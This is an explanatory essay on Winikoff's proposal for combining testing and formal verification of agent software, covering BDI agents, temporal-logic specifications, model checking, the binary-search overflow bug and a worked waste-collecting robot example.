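# Combining Testing and Formal Verification of Agent Software through Intermediate Steps

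## Agent programs and the ways of checking them

Agent software chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human direction. It controls robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft, and it schedules work in factories. Anyone who uses such a program needs grounds for believing that it will behave acceptably, and the two long-standing ways of getting them are testing and formal verification. Testing means running the real code and observing what happens, but it covers only a few of the possible cases. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a precise requirement in every case, though the proof usually applies to a simplified description of the program. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, argued that neither method is enough on its own for agents and proposed joining them through a series of intermediate techniques.

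### What an agent program looks like

Much of the research concerns BDI agents, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms are labels for data structures. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020) describe beliefs as the program's information about its surroundings and itself, desires (or goals) as states of affairs for it to bring about, and intentions as the goals it has committed to. The programmer writes a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger that makes it relevant, a context that must hold before the agent may use it, and a body of steps.

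Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give a short example, a plan for eating. In plain words it comes to this:

- Trigger: the agent has the goal of eating.
- Context: it believes that it has money and that it has no food.
- Body: get to the shop (a goal), buy food (an action), get home (a goal), eat (an action), then record the belief that it has eaten.

The program repeatedly takes in new events, updates its beliefs, picks a plan whose trigger and context fit, and carries out one step. Getting to the shop is itself a goal, so it triggers another plan, which may contain goals of its own. When a plan fails, many BDI languages automatically try another plan for the same goal, and if none is left, they go back to the goal above it and look for alternatives there. An agent that cannot reach the shop on foot might try the bus, and if there is no bus, give up on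 shopping and use a different plan for eating, such as ordering a meal. This persistence is intended, and it is also why a small plan library can produce an enormous number of paths through the program.

A language-model agent keeps the cycle but leaves the choice of the next step to a language model. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the usual loop. The surrounding program, called the harness, gathers the context. The model reads it and names a tool to call, meaning a function that might run a command or move a robot arm. The harness runs the tool and appends the result, and the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs to memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. This mapping from BDI is useful, but it omits a difference that matters for checking.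 Anyone can read a BDI plan library before the program runs and work out which plans could apply in a given situation. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that a language model can generate or change plans while the agent is running, in which case there is no complete library to read beforehand.

### Verification, validation and the specification

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably when people use it, whatever evidence supports that confidence. It includes verification and validation. Verification checks whether the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Validation checks whether the specification captures what people need. A program can pass verification but fail validation. Winikoff repeats an example from the software researcher Daniel Jackson about a radiotherapy machine, whose specification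 should concern the dose that reaches the patient. If it concerns only the dose that the software computes, the software can meet it while the patient receives a different dose.

It is hard to measure how much this matters in practice, but Donald MacKenzie examined roughly 1,100 accidental deaths up to 1992 in which computers played a causal part. Faulty interaction between people and machines accounted for over 90 percent of them, and software bugs for no more than 3 percent. The bug figure depends heavily on one event, a failed missile interception in 1991 that accounted for 28 of the 30 deaths, and the data predate most agent software. Even so, Winikoff seems right to conclude that checking code against a narrow specification would not have prevented most of the deaths MacKenzie examined.

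Specifications for agents often use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), describes the basic operators. A run of the program is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

- "Always p", written G p or □p, holds if p is true in every state of the run.
- "Eventually p", written F p or ◇p, holds if p is true in at least one state of the run.

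"Always" typically expresses safety (nothing bad happens) and "eventually" expresses liveness (something good happens). For the agent above, a safety property might be that it never buys food while believing that it already has some, and a liveness property that it eventually eats. The operators can also be combined, as in G(request → F reply), which requires that every request eventually gets a reply.

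A test can refute an "always" property by finding a single moment that violates it, but no finite run can refute an "eventually" property, because the agent might still eat later. A tester therefore has to choose a time limit, which changes the property being checked.

For BDI agents, the property can also refer to beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this property while standing somewhere else. Sometimes the code does not state a purpose to check against. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, point out that many plans react to an event without naming any goal. For example, a plan may send a robot to its charger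 whenever the battery runs low without stating the designer's aim of keeping the charge above some level.

Even with a clear goal G, "eventually G" can be the wrong requirement. It is too strong where success is impossible, say because something blocks the only path. Winikoff therefore tries a conditional version:

(I ∧ ∃A. [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

Here I stands for the assumptions about the starting state, A for a sequence of actions available to the agent, and P for the agent's program. [A]G means that G must hold after A. So the formula requires the program to succeed whenever some sequence of actions would succeed. This requirement is still too strong. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one, a winning action exists, but the agent cannot know which it is.

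"Eventually" is also too weak, since it allows any delay before success. One fix is to require that the program's cost be at most N times that of the best possible solution. Winikoff expected these fuller specifications to be considerably harder to verify, but had not yet tried.

### Five ways of checking

Testing runs the actual program on chosen cases and compares the results with the expected ones. The compiler, the libraries and the machine's arithmetic all take part, so a test can expose faults in any of them. But there can be too many cases to test them all. Winikoff cites an agent system for steel production that did very well in all its tests. Its developers still thought that before releasing it they would have to test every steel recipe with every possible configuration of cooling boxes. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues,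 2024) reports an IEEE working group's view that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify such systems. Agents that run at the same time also introduce timing errors, which may not recur when the tester repeats the case.

Simulation replaces the agent's world with a program that supplies what the agent perceives and controls the flow of time, so developers can repeat a run exactly and try dangerous situations without harm. Its usefulness depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulated system resembles the real one. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* that BDI programs often cannot run unchanged in a simulator, so developers may end up maintaining separate versions for simulation and deployment, which can become inconsistent. Their prototype runs the same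 agent code in both settings, but their trial with simulated drones showed that the way a simulator divides the agent's cycle into events can still produce misleading results.

Model checking automatically explores all reachable states of a model to determine whether a property holds. If the property fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, a run that leads to the failure, and Clarke considers these counterexamples invaluable for debugging. The main obstacle is state explosion. A system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion. Engineers respond by checking a simplified, abstract model, but the running code is not automatically derived from it. Fisher and colleagues instead use a modified Java virtual machine to explore the executions of the agent program itself, so nobody has to build a separate model.

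A proof establishes a property by reasoning and can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, a proof about a robot can hold for grids of every size, whereas a model checker that has dealt with a ten-by-ten grid has to start again for an eleven-by-eleven one. Starting in the 1960s, researchers constructed such proofs by hand from axioms and rules of inference for program statements. Clarke and colleagues recall that a short program might need a long proof and that the method did not scale well to large programs. Later work introduced software to help build and check the steps.

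A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and reports or blocks breaches of a stated property. It needs no model of the program and no prediction of which cases will arise, but it examines only the current run. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor can detect that a car with weakened brakes no longer slows down as it should, but cannot by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier or stop altogether. Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof, a use that Winikoff takes from the computer scientist John Rushby.

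Engineers can combine these techniques by using each one on the part of a system it suits. Fisher and colleagues suggest real-world testing for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control (such as an autopilot), and formal verification for the agent that makes the decisions. The agent is the easiest part to verify formally because it rarely works with exact sensor values and needs to know only whether a value has crossed a threshold. Verification can guarantee that the agent never deliberately takes an option it believes to be unsafe, but not that its beliefs are true.

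### Why neither tests nor proofs are enough

The familiar objection to relying on tests is that there are too many cases to cover. Winikoff adds that testing the parts of a plan separately does not test the whole. Suppose an agent has to get to a shop and buy food. A thousand tests of getting there all end at the shop, and a thousand tests of buying food, each starting at the shop with money, all succeed. The full plan can still fail if the agent takes a taxi and the fare uses up its money. The tester could start the purchase tests from every situation in which the first tests ended, but that would cover only the situations those tests happened to produce.

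Proofs can combine. Write {P} S {Q} for the claim that if P holds before step S, then S finishes with Q true. Given proofs of

{P₁} G₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} G₂ {Q₂}

and a proof that Q₁ implies P₂, it follows that {P₁} G₁; G₂ {Q₂}. In the shopping case the attempt breaks down at a visible point. The proof about buying assumes that the agent is at the shop with money, and the proof about travelling guarantees only that it is at the shop. The programmer then knows what to fix.

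This is harder with BDI agents than the rule suggests because they often pursue several intentions at once, interleaving their steps. De Silva and colleagues describe how an action in one intention can destroy a condition that another needs. For example, the agent might arrive with its money and spend it on something else before it buys the food. A combined proof must also rule out such interference.

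Proofs have their own weakness, because a proof holds only under its assumptions, and some of these may be so ordinary that nobody writes them down. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned about some of his code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." The standard example is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Jon Bentley published a version in *Programming Pearls*, with a proof that it was correct. In *Extra, Extra* (2006), Joshua Bloch, then a software engineer at Google, reported that Bentley's version contained a bug, and that the version Bloch had written for the Java library contained the same one. The bug had been in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

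The fault lies in the line that finds the middle:

mid = (low + high) / 2

This is right for mathematical integers, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,400,000,000, their sum wraps round to −1,694,967,296. Half of that is −847,483,648, so the program looks for an element at a negative position and crashes. The fault can appear once an array has about a billion elements. Writing the line as low + (high − low) / 2 avoids it.

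Bentley had partly anticipated the problem. Bertrand Meyer notes in Communications of the ACM that Bentley called his proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would show that the program was free of runtime errors such as word overflow. A generation of programmers relied on the proof despite this published caveat. Bloch's own fix for C and C++ had a similar problem, and he had to correct it in 2008 because it depended on the result of an overflowing addition, which the C standard leaves undefined.

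Bloch's conclusion that proving a program correct is not sufficient and that "you have to test it too" is fair, but testing had also missed the bug. Bentley had tested his program, but in the 1980s nobody had an array of a billion elements to try it on. Checking only small cases could have found the bug if the integers had been made smaller along with the array. With four-bit integers, whose largest value is 7, a search for the last item in a five-element array eventually sets low and high both to 4, and their sum overflows.

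## The proposal to change one thing at a time

Running binary search on every small array, with four-bit integers, is more thorough than ordinary testing, but it is not a proof because it leaves out larger arrays. Winikoff proposes using intermediate methods like this one to connect testing with proof. The developer compares two methods at a time, choosing methods that differ in only one respect. If their results disagree, the developer knows where to look for the cause.

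These comparisons are one part of a wider proposal, which Winikoff describes as somewhat tentative. In the other part, Winikoff follows Daniel Jackson in arguing that the strength and cost of the evidence should match the risk. Developers start by listing what could go wrong, including mistakes by users. Established engineering methods can help, such as fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of causes. They then use this list, called the error model, to decide what to test and what to check formally. They also write down what the software relies on, such as working sensors. For a cleaning robot, this exercise would change the goal from the robot believing that the floor is clean to the floor being clean.

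Winikoff adds that developers can prevent some errors by programming the interactions between agents at a higher level than individual messages, much as automatic memory management prevents a class of memory errors. The comparisons are not specific to agents, which Winikoff considers an advantage as long as the method also works for agents.

### The grid

Winikoff sorts techniques by coverage and abstraction. Coverage is how much of the possible behaviour a technique examines, and abstraction is how far the thing it checks is from the running code.

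| | Chosen cases | Every case within a bound | Every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very abstract** | – | – | Dynamical-systems analysis |
| **Abstract model** | Animation | Small-scope search | Model checking, proof |
| **Running code** | Testing | Systematic enumeration | – |

Systematic enumeration means running the implementation on every starting state within a scope, which is a bound on sizes and values. For a program that adds two integers, the scope might be all values from −8 to 7, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.

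Small-scope search explores every case of an abstract model within a scope. Winikoff, who calls it "shallow scope", gives the example of a robot on a three-by-three grid with at most one unit of rubbish in each square. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to place the rubbish. For each square, the robot may believe there is no rubbish, believe there is one unit, or not know, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible sets of beliefs. Together these give about ten million combinations, before counting the robot's position. A search tool can often handle many states of a model at once by representing them in a compact symbolic form, but Winikoff notes that this may be harder with an implementation.

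Animation means executing a specification on chosen cases to see what it allows. This can be awkward because a specification may require that a list be sorted without giving a method for sorting it. A tool may have to analyse such a specification before it can produce a result, and some specifications cannot be executed at all.

Dynamical-systems analysis is a way to study all the possible executions together and find where they end up. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that executions tend towards, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead there. For the robot, one could ask whether a clean grid is an attractor and which starting states belong to its basin. Winikoff found little work that used this approach to verify software. One difficulty is that programs move in discrete steps, while the mathematics usually describes continuous change.

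If a tool automatically generated the running code from a model, the model would count as concrete, however simple it looked, but the developer would have to trust the tool. Winikoff admits that some of the lines in the grid are imprecise. Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, explores the code itself but has to make approximations.

The cell for complete coverage of the running code is empty, although it is the one a developer would most like to fill. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, explain why it is so hard to fill. Running a program on every possible input would be a legitimate "proof by cases", but it takes too long even for trivial programs. They give the example of a Java method that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years.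 (The book's figure is 30,000 years, because it puts 2⁶⁴ at about 10²¹.)

Better analysis cannot remove the difficulty in general. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Pezzè and Young point out that an infallible check for almost any interesting property of a program's behaviour would solve this halting problem, so no such check can exist. A complete check of a particular program may still be possible. Model checking of an agent's own code comes close to filling the empty cell, but only for an assumed environment.

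### The three comparisons

Winikoff's route from testing to proof passes through the middle column of the grid:

1. Compare chosen tests with systematic enumeration, both on the running code.
2. Compare systematic enumeration of the code with small-scope search of the abstract model, both within a bound.
3. Compare small-scope search with model checking or proof, both on the abstract model.

Tests and enumeration use the same code, so a difference in what they find should come from the choice of cases. If both find the same errors, the developer has some reason to think that the tests are sufficient. If enumeration finds an error that the tests missed, the tests are inadequate, as happened in Winikoff's robot example with 100 random tests but not with 1,000. If the tests find an error that enumeration missed, the bound is too tight, because the failing test must have used a case outside it.

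Assessing the tests is still useful after enumeration has covered every case within the bound. The developer can compare the errors the tests catch with the full list, and so measure how well the method of choosing tests works. The developer can then use the same method for larger cases, where enumeration would take too long, although a method that catches every error on a small grid may miss some on a large one.

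The comparison between code and model keeps the coverage the same. If both have the same errors, the developer gains confidence that the model corresponds to the code. If an error appears in only one, either the model is too abstract or the model or code contains a mistake, and the developer has to trace the error to find out which. An error that appears only in the code may come from a detail the model omits, such as the largest integer the machine can store. An error that appears only in the model may be a false alarm, if the model allows a situation that the code prevents.

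A developer could instead compare a few tests of the code with animation of the model on the same cases, which would also change only the abstraction. Winikoff prefers systematic exploration because it gives stronger evidence, though still not certainty, that the code and the model correspond. A plan by Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and Maarten Sierhuis is closer to the simpler comparison. They considered models of astronauts working with software agents. The models were written in a complex language called Brahms. According to Winikoff, one option was to translate them into simplified programs in Jason, a BDI language, formally verify those programs, and compare their runs with runs of the Brahms models.

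Small-scope search and proof concern the same model, so comparing them tests whether the bound is wide enough. If both find the same errors, the bound does not seem to hide any. If model checking finds an error that small-scope search missed, the bound is too tight. It is more surprising if the search finds an error that the proof missed, because a proof is supposed to cover every case. Winikoff's rules do not deal with this result separately, but it occurs in the robot example, where the proof relied on unstated assumptions and the search included cases that violated them. The developer can then write down the missing assumptions and repeat the search with only the cases that satisfy them.

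The phrase "find the same errors" suits model checking, which produces counterexamples, better than proof. A successful proof provides no errors to compare, and a failed attempt may mean only that nobody has found the right argument. The useful way to compare a proof with small-scope search is to check whether the search still finds errors when the proof's assumptions hold.

A different problem with model checking is that it may not belong in the right-hand column. If the claim is about grids of any size, checking a ten-by-ten grid is only a bounded search, and comparing it with a smaller search cannot show that the bound is large enough to establish the claim for all grids.

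When two techniques differ in more than one respect, Winikoff advises adding intermediate steps. Suppose a developer has searched a model in the Alloy language within a small scope and model-checked a separate model in Promela, the language of the SPIN model checker. If the results differ, the cause could be the coverage or a difference between the models. Winikoff suggests model checking the Alloy model too, if the tools permit it. Searching the Promela model within the small scope would serve the same purpose. Either way, the developer applies one technique to both models, so any difference in those results comes from the models.

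### What the comparisons leave unchecked

Let S be the set of all possible starting states, B the set of starting states within the bound, and T the set that the developer tests. Suppose that all the tests lie within the bound, so that T ⊂ B ⊂ S. Write C(x) for the claim that the code behaves correctly from starting state x, and M(x) for the same claim about the model. The developer wants to establish C(x) for every x in S. If no technique finds an error, the evidence is as follows:

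- Testing supports C(x) for every x in T.
- Systematic enumeration supports C(x) for every x in B.
- Small-scope search supports M(x) for every x in B.
- Proof supports M(x) for every x in S.

None of this evidence comes from running the code on a state in S that lies outside B. Winikoff argues that the proof gives additional confidence that the correct behaviour seen within the bound will hold in all settings. That is true of the model, but extending it to the code requires the developer to assume that the code and the model also agree outside B. This assumption is an inductive inference from their agreement within B, and no amount of such agreement can prove it.

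The leap fails even for the simple Java addition method. Suppose the specification requires the ordinary mathematical sum, and the model uses mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. The developer chooses a scope of −8 to 7 and tests 20 of the 256 pairs. All the tests pass, and both the code and the model give the right answer for all 256 pairs. The model is also easy to prove right for all integers. All three comparisons show perfect agreement, yet the code gives the wrong answer for exactly a quarter of all pairs of 32-bit integers, because the sums of those pairs do not fit into 32 bits. The overflow in Bentley's binary search could go undetected in the same way.

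In this example, random tests over the full range of integers would have done better than enumeration. Each test has a one-in-four chance of exposing the fault, so ten tests would all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. If one did expose it, the developer would conclude that the bound is too tight, by Winikoff's rule for errors that appear only in the tests. But this rule can help only if some tests lie outside the bound. When T is entirely inside B, a deterministic program cannot fail a test and pass the enumeration. It therefore makes sense to place some tests outside the bound deliberately, because nothing else in the scheme can reveal a fault there.

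Winikoff also suggests repeating the small-scope search with a larger scope, to gain confidence that the smaller scope was large enough. This does not close the gap between the model and the program, because the larger search still uses the abstract model. In the addition example, the model gives the right answer at any scope. Shrinking the machine's limits along with the cases does help, as it does with binary search. With four-bit integers, 64 of the 256 pairs would overflow and the enumeration would find the fault, though the program would differ slightly from the one the developer intends to use.

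To justify small scopes, Winikoff cites the "shallow scope hypothesis", which holds that many errors in models show up within a fairly small scope. There is experimental evidence for this, but extending it to code requires assuming that differences between the code and the model also show up within a small scope. This is plausible when the code handles large cases the same way as small ones, but much less so when its behaviour changes at some threshold, such as the largest integer or the end of the available memory.

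Even within the bound, the evidence that the code matches the model is looser than it could be. Winikoff judges agreement by classes of error, such as getting stuck in an infinite loop or stopping with rubbish left on the floor. Let c(x) be the result of running the code from state x, and m(x) the result for the model, where each result is either "correct" or a class of error. Agreement by class requires only that the same results occur somewhere within the bound:

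{c(x) : x ∈ B} = {m(x) : x ∈ B}

Agreement run by run is stricter. It requires that

c(x) = m(x) for every x ∈ B

Suppose the code loops forever only when the robot starts in the left-hand corner, and the model loops forever only when the robot starts in the right-hand corner. If everything else works, the code and the model have the same classes of error but behave differently for both starting positions. Comparing classes of error can be enough to discover which assumptions a program needs, and this was one of Winikoff's main uses for the comparison. It gives weaker support for applying a proof about the model to the code, because that requires the two to behave alike in each case.

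Random choices make it harder to compare the code and the model run by run. If the robot picks its next square at random, the two may behave differently from the same starting state without either being wrong. The developer can then use conformance checking, which tests whether the model allows each observed run of the code. Random choices also make the enumeration incomplete, because running the program once from every starting state misses the runs in which it would have chosen differently. The same problem arises when several agents run at once and the order of their steps varies.

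Winikoff claims only that agreement gives "some confidence" at each step, and leaves open how much and whether anyone can measure it.

### Earlier ways of combining testing and proof

Others had suggested combining testing with proof before Winikoff, who claims novelty only for the details of the combination. Researchers had usually divided techniques for finding faults into dynamic ones, which run the program, and static ones, which analyse it without running it. Young and Taylor (1989), in *Rethinking the Taxonomy of Software Fault Detection Techniques*, argued that this division was a poor guide to how techniques could work together. They proposed dividing techniques instead into those that sample a program's possible executions, examining only some of them, and those that fold the executions, covering them all but ignoring some of the differences between them.

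A folded analysis of addition, for example, might record only whether each number is negative, zero or positive, which reduces the 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs to nine. In ordinary arithmetic, this is enough to show that two positive numbers have a positive sum, but not to determine the sign of a positive number plus a negative one.

Sampling corresponds roughly to the left-hand side of Winikoff's grid, and folding to the use of an abstract model. But a tool can fold a program automatically, whereas people may write an abstract model separately from the code, which is why the two need comparing. Winikoff notes that Young and Taylor dealt mainly with techniques that people would regard as testing and discussed proof only briefly.

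In a related scheme, Pezzè and Young classified techniques by how they fall short of perfect verification. Optimistic techniques, such as testing, may accept a faulty program, while pessimistic ones may reject a correct program. Many automated analyses are pessimistic and produce false alarms. A developer can also replace the property of interest with a simpler one. For example, the Java compiler checks whether any path through the code would use a variable before giving it a value, rather than whether the program will ever do so when it runs. It therefore rejects some programs because of paths they can never take.

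Winikoff's grid leaves out the choice of property, which can hide a difference between two techniques. A model checker can check an "eventually" property without the time limit that a tester needs, so a move from testing to model checking may change the property as well as the coverage or the abstraction. To change one thing at a time, the developer would need another step, perhaps running the model checker first with the tester's time limit and then without it.

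Other work linked testing and proof more directly. Winikoff describes a method by Richardson and Clarke that uses a formal specification to divide the possible inputs into groups, from which it generates tests. David Owen planted random faults in a specification and tried several tools on it. Nearly all the faults were easy for some tool to find, but at least one tool missed many of them. Owen then proposed a detailed process for using the tools together. Lowry, Boyd and Kulkarni (1998), in *Towards a Theory for Integration of Mathematical Verification and Empirical Testing*, treated combining testing and proof as a matter of weighing costs against benefits. Winikoff criticizes them for offering no specific way to combine the two other than doing each separately.

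Hardware engineers faced a similar choice between simulating a chip design and verifying it formally. Dill's *What's Between Simulation and Formal Verification?* (1998) proposed a classification that Winikoff considers similar in some ways to the grid, but with only one dimension. A single dimension cannot separate coverage from abstraction, so if two neighbouring techniques differ in both, either difference could explain a disagreement between their results.

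In *A Survey of Hybrid Techniques for Functional Verification*, Bhadra, Abadir and colleagues credit Dill with a convincing argument for combining methods and describe many combinations that hardware researchers later developed. In several of these, the output of one method becomes the input of another. For instance, Iwashita and colleagues used a formal model of a processor's control logic to generate test programs for simulation, in order to reach more of the design and find more bugs. Winikoff instead keeps the methods separate and uses their results to judge the tests, the model and the bound. The survey also notes that combining a formal method with an incomplete one, such as simulation, always gives an incomplete method.

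One of the hardware techniques links individual runs to the specification, which developers can't do by comparing only classes of error. Tasiran, Yu and Batson matched the steps of a simulated run of the detailed design to steps in its specification, and used a model checker to verify that each step was consistent with the specification. An engineer can then trace a mismatch to a particular step, but only in simulated runs.

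## The worked example of a waste-collecting robot

Winikoff tried all three comparisons on one small program, which controls a simulated robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. Parts of the robot's design are deliberately imperfect so that one example can illustrate several problems. The example therefore shows how the comparisons work, but not how often real agents have such problems.

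### The robot and its plans

These symbols describe the robot and its surroundings:

- m(ℓ) is the amount of rubbish that is really on square ℓ.
- v(ℓ) is the amount the robot has on record for that square, or ⊥ if it has no record.
- p is the robot's position, h the amount it is carrying, and c the most it can carry (at least 1).
- b is the set of squares with bins, which the robot knows from the start.

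The goal is h = 0 and v(ℓ) = 0 for every square ℓ. The robot can move directly to any square. Sensing sets v(p) to m(p). Dropping, which is possible only at a bin, sets h to 0. Picking up transfers t = min(c − h, m(p)) units, so h rises by t and m(p) falls by t. The robot then subtracts t from its record v(p) without sensing the square again.

The program has seven plans, and after every action except stopping it returns to the same goal.

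| Plan | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | v(p) = ⊥ | Sense |
| 1b | h = 0 and v(ℓ) = 0 everywhere | Stop |
| 1c | h = 0, v(p) = 0, and v(ℓ) > 0 for some ℓ | Move to such a square |
| 1c′ | h = 0, v(p) = 0, every v(ℓ) is 0 or ⊥, and some v(ℓ) is ⊥ | Move to an unknown square |
| 2 | h = 0 and v(p) > 0 | Pick up |
| 3 | h > 0 and the robot is not at a bin | Move to a bin |
| 4 | h > 0 and the robot is at a bin | Drop |

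### The proof

Winikoff proves informally that the robot always reaches its goal. The proof uses a number that cannot fall below zero and that keeps falling as the robot works. Let N be the largest amount of rubbish on any square at the start. Let w(ℓ) be v(ℓ) if the robot has a record for the square, and N + 1 if it does not. The measure is

M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

where the sum runs over all the squares. M is zero exactly when the robot has reached its goal.

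- Sensing replaces N + 1 with at most N, so M falls by at least 1.
- Picking up t units lowers v(p) by t and raises h/2 by t/2, so M falls by t/2.
- Dropping removes h/2 from M.
- Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. After plan 1c it picks up, after plan 1c′ it senses, and after plan 3 it drops its load, perhaps after sensing.

M therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero. The argument works for a grid of any size.

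### What the proof left out

The proof shows that the robot's actions make progress, but not that the robot always has an action available. If there are no bins, the robot picks up some rubbish and then plan 3 has nowhere to send it. The proof therefore relies on the unstated assumption that b ≠ ∅.

The proof also assumes that picking up removes something. If the robot's record shows one unit on a square that is empty, then t = 0, nothing changes, and plan 2 applies again, forever. To rule this out, the proof requires v(ℓ) = m(ℓ) or v(ℓ) = ⊥ for every square ℓ. In the model, this condition only has to hold at the start, because each of the four actions preserves it. On a real floor, it can become false later if the gripper slips or somebody drops litter.

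A false record can cause several different failures. If v(ℓ) = 0 but there is rubbish on the square, the robot has no reason to go there, and it finishes with the rubbish still on the floor. If v(ℓ) is greater than m(ℓ), the robot eventually gets into the infinite loop. If v(ℓ) is positive but too low, the result can depend on how much the robot can carry. Take v = 1 and m = 3, with the robot standing on the square and carrying nothing:

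| Capacity | Picks up | m afterwards | v afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | The robot treats the square as clean and leaves two units |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | The robot senses the square again and recovers |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 | The robot eventually stops with an error |

The robot recovers by accident, because the code stores "unknown" as −1 and a wrong subtraction produces that same value, which makes the robot look again.

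The value −2 has no meaning in the program. If the square has a bin, the robot drops its load there and stops at once because no plan applies. Otherwise, Winikoff explains, it takes its load to a bin, cleans the rest of the grid and then gets stuck, because it has no square left to visit and cannot stop normally while one record is not zero. The program then reports an error, although the floor is clean. With a capacity of 1, it reports success while the floor is still dirty.

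Winikoff lists further unstated assumptions, including that nothing blocks the robot's path and that the robot never breaks down and always knows where it is. The experiments did not vary any of these, so they could not show what happens when one is false.

### The results of the three comparisons

For the systematic enumeration, Winikoff ran the code from every starting state on a 2 × 2 grid, within fixed ranges. Each square had 0 to 3 units of rubbish, and each record was ⊥ or a number from 0 to 3. The capacity ranged from 1 to 4 and the initial load from 0 to the capacity, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 combinations. There were one to four bins and four starting squares. The total is

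5⁴ × 4⁴ × 14 × 4 × 4 = 35,840,000

These runs took just under 44 minutes, at about 13,600 per second. At that rate, a 3 × 3 grid with the same ranges would take about 1,350 years.

The enumeration was not quite complete even within these ranges. There are 15 ways to place at least one bin on four squares, but the total allows for only one arrangement of each number of bins. Most of the others are rotations or reflections, but two bins side by side are not equivalent to two in opposite corners, so the enumeration must have left out one of the two. The omission is unlikely to hide a type of error, since the robot can move straight to any bin, but it could affect the distances.

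The enumeration found four types of error:

1. The robot finished with rubbish still on the floor.
2. It went into an infinite loop.
3. It recovered by accident when a record became −1.
4. It got stuck when a record became −2.

A separate run without bins added the failure of plan 3.

For comparison, Winikoff ran the same code from random starting states, all with bins. Each square had a 50 percent chance of containing rubbish, and each record had a 10 percent chance of being a random number and was otherwise ⊥. A hundred tests found only the unfinished cleaning and the infinite loop. A thousand tests, which took less than half a second, found all four types of error. The −2 error is rare because it occurs only when a square has m = 3 and v = 1 and the robot has a capacity of at least 3.

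The thousand tests therefore did as well as the enumeration's 35.84 million runs, at least at finding types of error. But both found errors only because the robot was allowed to start with false records. A tester could reasonably have set every record to ⊥, since a new robot has not seen the floor. With at least one bin, every test would then have passed, and the enumeration would have found nothing either. Somebody first had to consider that the robot's records might be wrong, and the list of possible errors is meant to help testers think of such possibilities.

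Winikoff then wrote an abstract model in Prolog, a logic programming language, and searched it on a 2 × 2 and a 2 × 4 grid. Both searches found the same types of error as in the code, with one exception. The model does not allow negative records, so it reports an error where the code would store −1 or −2. The comparison revealed this difference between model and code, and its cause was easy to find. The difference does no harm as long as the records are accurate or unknown, because then they never become negative.

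It is less clear that this comparison kept the coverage the same, because Winikoff does not give the ranges of values for the model. On the 2 × 4 grid, they must have been narrower than the code's. The code's ranges would give 20⁸ (25.6 billion) combinations of rubbish and records, but the search covered only 13,436,928 cases. The two grids produced the same types of error, which Winikoff takes as a sign that the smaller one was large enough.

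Finally, Winikoff repeated the search with the assumptions missing from the proof, requiring at least one bin and setting every record to ⊥. On the larger grid, this left 3,346,110 cases, none of which produced an error. The proof also allows the robot to start with accurate records of some squares, which this search excluded. The robot reaches many such states during a run, so this is probably a small gap.

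Winikoff concludes that the results together give confidence that the program is correct. They give some, but the three pieces of evidence are not independent, because Winikoff wrote the program, the model and the proof from the same one-page description. A misunderstanding could therefore affect all three. Also, no software checked the proof.

The code also lacks much of what makes agents hard to test. The plans are in the notation of AgentSpeak, a BDI language, but Winikoff wrote the program in Lua, a general scripting language. The program had one robot with one goal, and no library of alternative plans to try after a failure. The comparisons worked well on this program, but this is little evidence of how they would work on an agent that interleaves several intentions. Winikoff left a larger, more realistic case study to future work.

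### Success where success is possible

If there is rubbish but no bin, it seems unfair for the specification to count failing to clean up as a fault. Winikoff's conditional formula avoids this by requiring success only when some sequence of actions would succeed. Without a bin, no sequence reaches the goal, so the program meets the requirement whatever it does. The infinite loop still counts as a fault, because the robot could have sensed the square and corrected its record.

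The formula ignores what the agent knows, so it requires too much in the example of the prize behind one of two doors. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, analyse the same problem with a traveller at a fork, where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. They write S for "has a strategy", K for "knows" and H for "knows how". If p is future prosperity, then S p and K S p are both true of the traveller, but H p is false. H p is true only if the same strategy works in every situation the traveller cannot tell apart from the real one.

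Winikoff believed that the formula could be repaired by representing the agent's information, but did not work out how. The obvious repair, requiring success only when the agent knows how to succeed, is too weak. An agent that refuses to open either door would satisfy this requirement, even though it gives up a 50% chance of winning the prize.

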